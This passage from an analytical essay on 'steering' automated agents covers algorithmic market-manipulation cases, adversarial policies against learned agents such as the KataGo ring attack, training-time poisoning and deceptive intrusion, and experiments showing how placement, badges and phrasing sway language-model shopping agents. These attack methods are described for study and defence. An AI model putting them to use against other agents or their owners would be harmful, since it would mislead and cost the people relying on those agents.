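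Webster made the majority's most important argument for anyone who runs an automated agent in paragraph 75 of the judgment. She wrote that large firms program trading robots to save money. A firm may sensibly choose a simple program even though others will sometimes profit from its predictable responses, because a more careful program might cost more than those losses. She was uneasy about using criminal penalties to stop other investors from adapting to a pattern the firm had chosen.

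That is a reasonable account of how a firm might decide, but Webster did not find that Timber Hill had weighed these costs. If nobody at the firm knew about the flaw, its decision to run a crude robot is harder to see as a choice to accept the losses. Even a firm that did accept its own losses could not agree to distorted prices on behalf of everyone else who used them.

The defence had compared the robot to a bad trader, whom anyone may lawfully outwit. In paragraph 93, Tønder rejected the comparison because a person who kept trading this way would soon notice the losses and stop. The robot could not correct itself and would continue until somebody responsible for it discovered the mistake. The two men were therefore able to repeat the trick for months, creating false prices every time.

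The difference between people and fixed programs is real, but it's also a reason to supervise the programs more closely. Timber Hill's staff could have noticed the losses, as a human trader would have. Tønder's position is stronger on the effect on the market, because artificial prices mislead third parties just as much whether they come from a careless firm or a careful one.

### Mango Markets and profit from somewhere else

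The Norwegian traders made their money on the shares themselves. Avraham Eisenberg could afford to lose money on his purchases because they raised the value of something else he owned.

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency platform where a program set how much each customer could borrow, based on the total market value of their holdings. In October 2022, Eisenberg traded with himself on the platform to build a large position in contracts that followed the price of its token, MNGO. He also bought MNGO on other exchanges, whose prices the program relied on. The token's price rose sharply, the contracts gained value, and the program let him withdraw about $110 million of other customers' cryptocurrency.

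Suppose, using invented round figures, that a trader holds contracts that gain as much as 400 million tokens would when the token's price rises. He spends $5 million on tokens in a thin market and raises the price from 4 cents to 50 cents. The contracts now show a profit of $184 million, and the program lends him $110 million against it. If the price then collapses, he loses most of his $5 million and his collateral becomes nearly worthless, but he keeps the $110 million he borrowed. He was on both sides of the contracts, so the matching loss falls on his other account, which he can abandon.

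In general, a manipulator with a position in a linked market makes money if

H × ΔP > K

where H is the number of units in the linked position, ΔP is the change in price, and K is the loss on the trades that caused it. Fischel and Ross showed why K is usually positive. They did not show that H is small.

Gina-Gail Fletcher developed this reply in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (2018). She calls the practice open-market manipulation and argues that it can be profitable, especially for someone who holds a derivative or another contract whose value depends on the manipulated price. She also argues that legitimate-looking trades can make prices less accurate and reduce confidence in the market, just as false orders can. She therefore thinks the law should be able to treat such trades as illegal because of the trader's purpose, even if each trade would be lawful for someone else. A few years later,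 she proposed that the law stop requiring intent when algorithms manipulate markets.

The Mango case supports her claim about profit, although it didn't involve only real trades. Eisenberg acquired the contracts partly by trading with himself, and Fischel and Ross would have classed those trades as fictitious. His purchases on other exchanges were real, and the lending program correctly recorded the price they produced. But it wrongly treated that price, which a few million dollars could create, as the amount the collateral could be sold for. A program that averaged prices over a longer period would have been harder to mislead.

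A New York jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025 for two separate reasons.

Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. The court in Manhattan could hear it only if an essential part of the crime had occurred in its district. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), prosecutors pointed to staff in Manhattan who had helped one of the exchanges identify the manipulation, and to an investor in Poughkeepsie who had been unable to withdraw tokens because of the false price. Subramanian held that neither was part of what Eisenberg himself had done. He did not acquit Eisenberg on those counts, which left the Justice Department to decide whether to prosecute again, as Bloomberg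 Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported.

Judge Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg outright of wire fraud because prosecutors had not shown a material false statement. They had argued that Eisenberg, by pressing the "borrow" button, implied that his collateral was valuable and that he would repay. Subramanian replied that Mango had no terms of service and no stated duty to repay, and that "the platform automatically measured the actual value of his collateral". DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the opinion at length.

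The program measured the current market price accurately, but the phrase "actual value" obscures the fact that nobody could have sold Eisenberg's whole position at that price. Subramanian's reasoning shows that a manipulator can mislead a program this way without committing fraud.

Prosecutors appealed the acquittal. In a brief of 22 December 2025, they argued that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment and that Mango's user guide had said so. They also argued that the program didn't make the case special, because banks also use software to approve loans and people had been able to change or pause Mango's code. The appeal appears to be undecided. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) still described the charges as overturned in November 2026.

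The acquittal only partly supports the slogan "code is law", the belief that anything a blockchain program permits is legitimate, though the slogan's supporters welcomed it. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge considered Mango's design relevant only to what happened on Mango. He assessed the trading on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market. A lending program's rules can hardly authorise someone to manipulate prices elsewhere.

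### Bait for trading bots

The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno also misled programs with genuine transactions, but combined them with false data. The programs operated on Ethereum, a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. The network adds transactions in batches called blocks and selects one participant, called a validator, to add each block.

Many blockchain transactions are publicly visible before they enter a block, and some trading bots use this to make "sandwich" trades. When a bot detects a pending purchase of a token, it buys the token first, waits for the other purchase to raise the price, and then sells. The bot's profit depends on the order of the three trades, so its owner needs to be confident that nobody will rearrange them.

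In April 2023, when the network selected one of their validators, the brothers submitted eight purchases of rarely traded tokens as bait. The bots arranged to buy about $25 million of these tokens first, expecting to sell them moments later. Software called MEV-Boost was supposed to protect the order of such trades. A service called a relay passes a proposed block to the validator, who signs a summary of it, called a header, before seeing the full contents.

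The brothers' validator signed a header in which two important fields contained only zeros. The relay did not check those fields and released the block's contents. The brothers then replaced their purchases with sales, so the bots bought the tokens from them and had no chance to resell at a profit. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes an example from the trial in which a bot exchanged $2.3 million for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

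Baiting the bots was a case of steering, while signing the false header was closer to hacking. Anyone on Ethereum may submit a purchase. The bots correctly detected that these purchases were waiting and responded as the brothers intended. The zeros in the header were false data that the brothers sent to another program to exploit a bug.

Without the bug, the bait would also have been self-defeating, as Fischel and Ross would have predicted. If the brothers had let their purchases go through in the original order, the bots would have bought first, sold at a higher price and made money at the brothers' expense.

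### How the brothers won

The trial ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. At a later hearing on whether to acquit the brothers without a second trial, the lawyers argued over whether the bait amounted to a promise. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that prosecutors considered it deceptive to offer a purchase and then switch it to a sale. James's lawyer, Patrick Looby, answered that the transactions contained no promise about where they would appear in the block.

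Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether the penalty that the network had automatically imposed on the brothers for the invalid signature worked like a rule. Looby called it only a "disincentive". The distinction matters for defining an allowed action, because a network can make an action expensive without forbidding it. Prosecutors had a better argument from MEV-Boost's specifications, which stated that the software was meant to stop validators from modifying blocks. Its developers also fixed the bug within 24 hours.

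Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning one capable of influencing the person or program that receives it. Clarke found no misrepresentation in the transactions. *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes her finding that they "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". She also held that the zeros "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", the relay.

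Her treatment of the relay resembles Ward and colleagues' test of deception. The relay never read the two fields, so it would have released the block whatever they contained. Similarly, the kettle program would have posted the same price whatever its rival had in stock.

This makes sense as a rule about fraud, but it means a relay's owner could be a victim of fraud only if the relay checked the fields, however poorly. Owners whose programs made no checks would have less protection than those whose programs checked poorly, even if they lost the same amount.

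Clarke said she was ruling only on the charges, not on whether the conduct was right or moral or broke other laws. She called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", which resembles the argument that poker players accept bluffing. That description fits the bots' owners, who earned money by trading ahead of strangers. But the owners testified at trial that they would not have let the bots make these trades had they known what would follow. Traders can accept aggressive competition without accepting that someone will break open a sealed block.

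### When purpose is easy to prove

Motive was perhaps the easiest part of these cases, although Fischel and Ross had expected courts to struggle with it. Webster had no trouble finding that the Norwegian traders meant to move the price. Eisenberg called his scheme a "successful and legal trading strategy", and the brothers' lawyers defended their clients' strategy as legitimate. Each defence relied on the law allowing the conduct, not on an innocent explanation for it.

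Motive is easier to establish when the trader on the other side is a program, because an investigator can replay the trades against a copy that keeps its prices fixed. Nobody can do this with a market full of people. If Timber Hill's robot in the example had kept its prices at 100.00 and 100.40, the same trades would have lost 416 kroner instead of making 596, so the whole profit came from the robot's response. A single loss-making sequence might still have an innocent cause, such as a change of mind, but 42 of them would be hard to explain that way.

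The replay removes much of the uncertainty that worried Fischel and Ross. It is still evidence of what a trader wanted, so it doesn't provide the definition they thought impossible. It also helps Fletcher, whose argument that purpose can make a legitimate-looking trade unlawful depends on courts being able to identify purpose reliably.

The harder problem for her is that a test based on purpose can cover too many trades. In Webster's example, a respected investor buys a share so that admirers will push up its price. This investor would fail the same replay test, because the purchase would make no profit if the admirers ignored it. Norwegian prosecutors don't charge such investors. A law based on purpose would have to cover them too, unless lawmakers could explain why misleading admirers is more acceptable than misleading a robot.

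The American acquittals do not resolve this, because both judges applied a fraud statute that requires a material misrepresentation. The jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities manipulation, the charge closest to Fletcher's position. The court overturned that conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong venue, so it never had to decide whether real purchases made for that purpose were lawful.

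## Learned agents defeated by an opponent's behaviour

The two Norwegian traders could work out Timber Hill's rule by watching its prices, because the rule was simple and written by a person. A neural network learns its rule through training, and its weaknesses may lie in situations that never came up in training. An adversary can still find them by training a second program against the network. The second program learns an adversarial policy, a way of behaving in a shared environment that makes another learned agent fail because of what that agent observes.

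### Winning by falling over

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea with simulated robots. Most earlier attacks on such agents had added noise to the agents' observations. Gleave and colleagues objected that a pedestrian can't change arbitrary pixels in a car's camera image, and a trader can't alter other people's orders in a rival's data feed. They therefore let the adversary control only the body of the target's opponent.

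In one of Gleave and colleagues' games, a two-legged runner tries to cross a finishing line and a blocker tries to stop it. The targets in these games had learned by playing against old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The blocker couldn't inspect the runner's network. It learned by trial and error, receiving a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. Because the runner no longer learned, it was part of the blocker's environment, as in McMahan and colleagues' later proof.

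The new blocker collapsed into a contorted position on the ground and never stood up, and the runner often fell over without being touched. To check that the runner was responding to its observations of the blocker, Gleave and colleagues fixed its reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blindfolded runner |
|---|---|---|
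| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | About 1% |

The blindfolded runner did worse against an ordinary blocker, but the adversary could almost never beat it. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time, so the adversary had learned something more specific than behaving strangely.

The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses at once. There the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over 88% of the time while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time, less than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did much worse when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an agent is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the numbers it observes. The adversary controlled 24 of these numbers with the two-legged body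 and 15 with the four-legged one. That explanation may be right, but four-legged robots are also harder to topple.

Training the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from nearly nine in ten to about one in ten, but the runner also lost its ability to handle an ordinary blocker. Another runner, trained against both, kept more of its old skill, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

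Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners and got new adversaries that won at least as often as the first. These lay flat on the ground and tripped the runners. Tripping is physical obstruction and doesn't depend on confusing the runners, so Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that retraining had protected them against confusion.

### The attack on KataGo

The robots weren't especially good at their games, which may be why they failed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose a much stronger target, KataGo, then the best publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and the amount of search is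 measured in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

The adversary learned in much the same way, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming an opponent like itself. The adversary could run that network on any position but couldn't read its weights. Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

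Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

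The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It beat the patched KataGo in 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits per move, and the unpatched one in 97.3%. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo somewhat, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which would take a good home computer over an hour per move.

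The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. Its moves therefore make sense only because of how KataGo responds to them, which satisfies the purpose test for steering. The moves are also legal, and KataGo sees every stone correctly.

The ring-building adversary was trained against one Go program, and without further training it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman programs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot run by somebody else more than 90% of the time, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous advantage. Keeping a program's weights secret is therefore weak protection if a similar program is public and the trick is simple enough to learn.

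### Three defences that failed

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, except when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program. Using a slightly different version of the same attack, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

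Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested whether a more extensive defence would work in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They studied later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much of this special practice, and built two defended programs.

One defender was trained in an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, it trained against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the new defender. Adversarial games made up 18% of the defender's practice, far more than KataGo's developers had risked, and the rest was ordinary self-play to preserve its skill.

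Tseng and colleagues built the other program to test whether the type of neural network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might have trouble following a large ring. They replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it to roughly the level of top professionals.

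They attacked each program with newly trained adversaries. The 27% in the third row comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI.

| Defended program | New attack | Target's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
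| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race, final defender | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race, final defender | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Arms race, final defender | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones unnecessarily, in a line of play that relies on capturing one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule and even receives an input that marks the moves it forbids.

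The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games against a defender using 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. It had almost no success at 4,096 visits, where the original attack on KataGo had succeeded easily. The last adversary in the series did better against defenders that searched more, but its training took 26% as much computation as the defender's.

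Each defender also learned to beat the adversary it practised against, usually more than 95% of the time. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough attacks, which would require a way to find them using much less computation.

Human players see the ring attacks as a single trick, but the attacks vary in the size of the ring, the number of empty points around it, and whether the stones inside it are safe or nearly captured. These features combine in many ways, and what the networks learned about some combinations didn't carry over reliably to others. Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that training through self-play is the cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own blind spots is unlikely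 to discover them.

### Other opponents and partners

Work from 2025 mostly extends the idea to other settings or makes adversaries easier to find. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to design the adversary's rewards, whereas Gleave and colleagues simply rewarded winning. It also looks for critical states, in which one bad action by the target does disproportionate damage, so the adversary can concentrate on them. The adversary sees the target's observations as well as its own, but can influence the target only through its own actions.

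With more than two parties, it is harder to tell whether anyone has been misled. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies attacks by a neutral third party, criticises an earlier attack that took over one member of a cooperating team. The team may have failed because the others lost an ally, not because that member's behaviour confused them. The failure rate also rose severely when one member acted at random.

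*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) offers a way to rule out plain sabotage. The adversary still tries to minimise the target's score, but its policy must be a best response to some possible partner. Formally, the adversary chooses m to minimise U(a, t), subject to a being in BR(m), where a is the adversary's policy, t is the target's policy, U is the target's score, m is the imagined partner's policy, and BR(m) is the set of best responses to m. In a game where both cooks want to serve meals, this condition would exclude a cook who throws every plate on the floor and allow one who follows a sensible but unfamiliar division of labour. If the target can't cope with the second cook, the fault lies in the target's policy.

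### Messages that carry no information

All these adversaries do something that matters to the game, even if they only lie down in the opponent's way. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) asked how much an adversary could achieve by controlling only features that don't matter to the game. For example, a trader might place orders so far from the current price that they will never trade, or a company might rent a billboard that appears in the background of a self-driving car's training data.

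In their model, a learner sees the full state s with a message m = f(s) attached. The message doesn't affect rewards or what happens next, and it adds no information because it depends only on s. The adversary must choose f before training starts and keep it fixed until training ends.

Lu and colleagues proved that such messages can't influence a tabular learner, which stores a separate entry for every combination of state and message. The proof assumes that all the entries for a given state start out the same. Suppose the states are A and B, and the messages are 0 and 1. If the adversary always attaches 0 to A and 1 to B, the learner only uses the entries (A, 0) and (B, 1). If the adversary always attaches 0 to both, it only uses (A, 0) and (B, 0). Either way, the learner uses one entry for each state, with the same starting value, and updates it from the same experience, so it behaves identically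 throughout training.

Neural networks don't have separate entries. An adjustment that improves the output for one state also changes the output for others, and the message can affect how. The simplest case is a learner that estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of its inputs. Let the inputs be (1, 0, m) for state A and (0, 1, n) for state B, where m and n are the messages. If the estimate for A is too low by δ and the learner takes a step of size α, the estimates change as follows:

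change at A = α × δ × (1 + m²)

change at B = α × δ × m × n

If both messages are 0, learning about A doesn't change the estimate for B. If m is 1 and n is −1, every increase in A's estimate lowers B's, so the learner partly undoes what it learned earlier. If both are 1, the two estimates rise together, which helps if the states have similar values.

Lu and colleagues observed both effects in neural networks learning to balance a pole on a cart. When a hostile adversary chose the messages, what the network learned from the early part of an attempt interfered with what it learned from the end. Messages chosen by a friendly adversary made the early and late learning reinforce each other, and the network learned faster.

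During training, the adversary also taught a simulated robot arm to associate its messages with certain movements. Afterwards, it steered the arm to a point it chose by changing the messages, almost as accurately as if it had controlled the arm directly. Because the messages shaped the policy during training, this attack is closer to data poisoning than the attacks on KataGo are.

The adversary needs a lot of training. To find good messages for the cart, Lu and colleagues trained more than eight million learners from scratch, though this took only two hours on four graphics processors. A trader could hardly rerun a rival's training that often, so would need a good simulation of it. Lu and colleagues also proved that a learner guaranteed to reach the best policy will do so despite the messages, though perhaps more slowly. Neural networks seldom have such a guarantee. As a first defence, the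 researchers recommend removing inputs that outsiders can control and the task doesn't need, such as orders far from the market price.

### Shaping what a learner practises on

An adversary can also teach an agent a bad policy by changing how the agent's partner or opponent acts during training. The agent then learns its best response to that behaviour. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this implicit poisoning because the adversary never alters the agent's data or rewards.

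In their simplest example, a learner can choose *a*, *b* or nothing. It scores 1 for matching its partner's choice, 0 for failing to match, and a fixed amount r between 0 and 1 for doing nothing. The partner normally chooses *a* every time, so the learner should too. Suppose an adversary controls the partner and wants the learner to do nothing. If the partner chooses *a* with probability p, the learner can earn an average of p by choosing *a* or 1 − p by choosing *b*. One of these is always at least 0.5, so the attack is impossible unless r is more than 0.5.

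If r is 0.6, a partner that chooses *a* 55% of the time is enough to teach the learner to do nothing, because the learner earns 0.55 on average by choosing *a* and 0.6 by doing nothing. When the partner goes back to choosing *a* every time, the learner still does nothing and earns 0.6, although it could now earn 1 by choosing *a*.

An adversary who can set the learner's rewards directly can always make the policy it wants the learner to follow the best one. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that an adversary who can only influence the learner through its own actions may be unable to do this. They also proved that deciding whether it can is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in all cases unless P equals NP. The problem is easy in some special cases, such as when the adversary's actions affect the learner's rewards but not what happens next.

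They tested their methods in several simulations. In one, the learner stocked a warehouse and the adversary decided how much customers ordered. By changing the pattern of orders, the adversary could induce the stocking policy it wanted. Steering the learner was harder when the adversary controlled only part of the partner's behaviour, or when the learner was less precise in finding its best response.

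Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), at the research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency, applied the idea to computer security in a simulator called FARLAND. A learned defender watches counts of events such as file transfers, web requests and failed connections on each machine. It can isolate a suspicious machine or move it to a decoy network. FARLAND's deceptive intruder acts on the network to create log entries that are accurate but misleading. Earlier work often assumed that an intruder could rewrite the defender's logs, but encryption can prevent that.

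The intruder must decide which observation would push the defender's learning in the wrong direction, and then find actions that would probably produce it. Molina-Markham and colleagues propose using existing attack methods to choose the observation and statistical inference to find the actions.

In a simulated network of ten machines, some defenders learned to trap an ordinary intruder in a decoy network, where it stole fake data. When the intruder mixed in actions that resembled those of authorised users, it got the real data most of the time, and the defender never learned a suitable policy. This was an illustration with one learning algorithm, so it is weak evidence of how often such deception would work. The attack as a whole also falls outside steering because the intruder had first broken into the machines, although any employee may copy a file.

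### Which failures training can cure

An agent can fail against an opponent in two ways that look the same from outside. Its policy may respond badly to an observation because it is unfamiliar, even though it contains everything needed for a good response. Or the agent may draw a reasonable but false conclusion because the opponent has produced evidence that usually indicates a different situation.

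KataGo's losses are clear cases of a policy responding badly to what it observes. The whole board is visible, and an amateur can see the danger to the ring. The runner's falls are the same kind of failure, since it did better once it could no longer observe the adversary. More training can fix such failures in principle, because a better response to the same observation exists. But Tseng and colleagues showed that, in practice, a learner may have to train on many variations before it generalises.

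Misleading evidence is a different problem. Suppose a trading program earns 3 cents by buying after a large bid appears, if the bid is sincere, and loses 5 cents if it is false. If a fraction q of such bids are false and the program can't tell which, buying earns on average

3(1 − q) − 5q = 3 − 8q

The program should keep buying as long as q is below 37.5%. When one large bid in five is false, it earns 1.4 cents on average but still loses 5 cents to every spoofer. Through training, it can learn the value of q, and so when to stop trusting large bids, but it can't learn to distinguish identical observations. In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, the market maker knew exactly how common spoofing was, and spoofers still profited.

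Adding more agents may not help either. In *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Liu and colleagues study an adversary who changes the appearance of an object that several agents can see, for instance by making something worthless look like a valuable target. The agents all see the same disguise, so their errors are correlated, and sharing their observations would make the false conclusion look better supported. In their models, this attack could do about as much damage as tampering with each agent's perception separately.

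Implicit poisoning can make further training harmful. The learner that chose to do nothing was responding soundly to its partner's behaviour, and more training with that partner would only have reinforced that choice. Agents that keep retraining after deployment on data their own actions elicit face a similar risk.

FARLAND's defender might have suffered from either failure. A developer could find out which by training the defender for much longer against the deceptive intruder and, in a separate experiment, letting it see which machines the intruder controls. If longer training were enough, the logs already contained the information the defender needed. If only the extra information helped, the defender would need better evidence than the logs provide, however long it trained.

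## Language-model agents that shop, browse and negotiate

A shopping assistant built on a language model reads the same product pages as people, and sellers write those pages to influence their readers. Since 2025, several research groups have built test shops where they can change one ordinary feature, such as a product's position or a badge, and count how often an agent's choice changes. Some of these studies also test lies and hidden commands, which fall outside the definition of steering.

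| Manipulation | Examples from the experiments | Is it steering? |
|---|---|---|
| True and allowed | A place in the top row, a real discount, a fast reply, "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" | Yes, if somebody chose it for the agent's response and the response did harm |
| False statement | An invented restaurant award, made-up reviews | No, because consumer law and shops' own rules generally forbid it |
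| Hidden instruction | Text in a listing that orders the agent to choose that seller | No, this is prompt injection |

A popularity claim such as "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" is allowed if it is true, but the agent reads the same words whether or not it is. The claim would probably count as semantic manipulation in the *AI Agent Traps* taxonomy either way. Several of the experiments below treat such claims as true.

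### Position, price and badges

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and randomly changing their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags. The agent received a screenshot and instructions to choose well for a typical person, then put one product in the basket. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made between 3,700 and 4,000 usable choices.

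The researchers then fitted a standard model of consumer choice, which gives each product j a score U(j). The chance that the agent chooses it is

P(j) = exp(U(j)) / (exp(U(1)) + … + exp(U(8)))

The score rises with a product's rating, its number of reviews and a good position, and falls by e times the logarithm of its price.

The models' choices depended heavily on a product's position. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner an estimated 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row about 27% of the time. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 also favoured the left-hand column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right.

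The next table shows what happens to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A warning that only a few items remained had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to choose the product.

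The estimates also give each feature a value in money. If a feature adds b to the score, the seller can multiply the price by exp(b / e) without changing the score. For Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" adds 1.060 and e is 1.623. The multiplier is therefore 1.92, so a seller with that tag could charge 92% more and sell just as often.

The platform awards that tag, but sellers can often buy a better position, which comes with a "Sponsored" label. If the effects of the position and the label are added together, a seller who moved from the bottom row to a sponsored place directly above could charge about 96% more with Claude Sonnet 4, 64% more with GPT-4.1, and only 4% more with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two larger figures probably extrapolate well beyond the price changes in the experiment. Still, the same advertisement could be a bargain or nearly worthless, depending on which model the customer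 uses.

Telling the models to ignore position barely helped. The effect also persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain ranked list of product data, so the models weren't just misreading an image.

Sellers can also rewrite their descriptions. The researchers gave a second model the page and each product's market share, then asked it to improve one description without inventing any features. The rewrites raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. Three-quarters of them made no significant difference, but one raised an iPhone cover's share by 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A seller could pay to use the same model as its customers and test wording on it indefinitely, much as the attackers of KataGo practised on a copy.

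Tricks found this way may not last, though. When the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced a preview version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

### Does the buyer lose anything?

If eight products are equally good, an agent that always picks the one at the top left does its owner no harm. Steering requires a harmful response, and a change in how often the agent chooses something isn't enough to show harm.

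Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models. An agent compared two product pages, one of which might carry an added sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" The researchers used 50 pairs of products and ten sentences, and 30 people faced the same choices for comparison. They then repeated the agents' trials with pairs in which both products had the same rating and price. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the chance of choosing the product with the added sentence.

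| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.9 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3.7 | 11.7 |

GPT-5 seemed to use a weak clue to break ties, which is reasonable. When ratings and prices differed, they mostly determined its choice. One of the ten sentences was also "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", a real discount that many buyers should take. The agents also weren't told what their users wanted. When Cherep and colleagues told them that the user distrusted expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect.

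Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much extra an agent would pay for a product because of a single sentence. They showed the agent two products with the same rating and specifications, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½, where S(g) is the share of choices that go to the product with the added sentence when it costs a fraction g more than the other. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models. The fullest results are for GPT-4o, now an old model, choosing headphones.

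| Added sentence | Chosen at equal prices | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral, factual sentence | About 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% |

When prices were equal, a dull sentence worked as well as the claim of 10,000 customers, but only the popularity claim was worth much money. GPT-4o would pay about $17 extra for a $130 pair of headphones with that claim.

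Even so, the $17 may not all be wasted. A product that 10,000 people chose may well be better than one that few people wanted, so a fully informed owner might pay something for it. The last row of the table is much harder to justify, because there the rival product carried the sentence "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which gives exactly the same information. GPT-4o would have paid about $29 more on a $130 purchase because of how the seller had phrased a fact. If a seller chose the phrasing for that reason, all four conditions for steering are met.

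The effect of this phrasing varied widely between models. Its price-equivalent was 7.6% for Claude Sonnet, 1.6% for GPT-4o mini and zero for Llama 3.3 70B. Nova Micro kept choosing the favoured phrasing at more than double the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices differed by 10%. Because it barely responded to price, its result is weak evidence about the phrasing.

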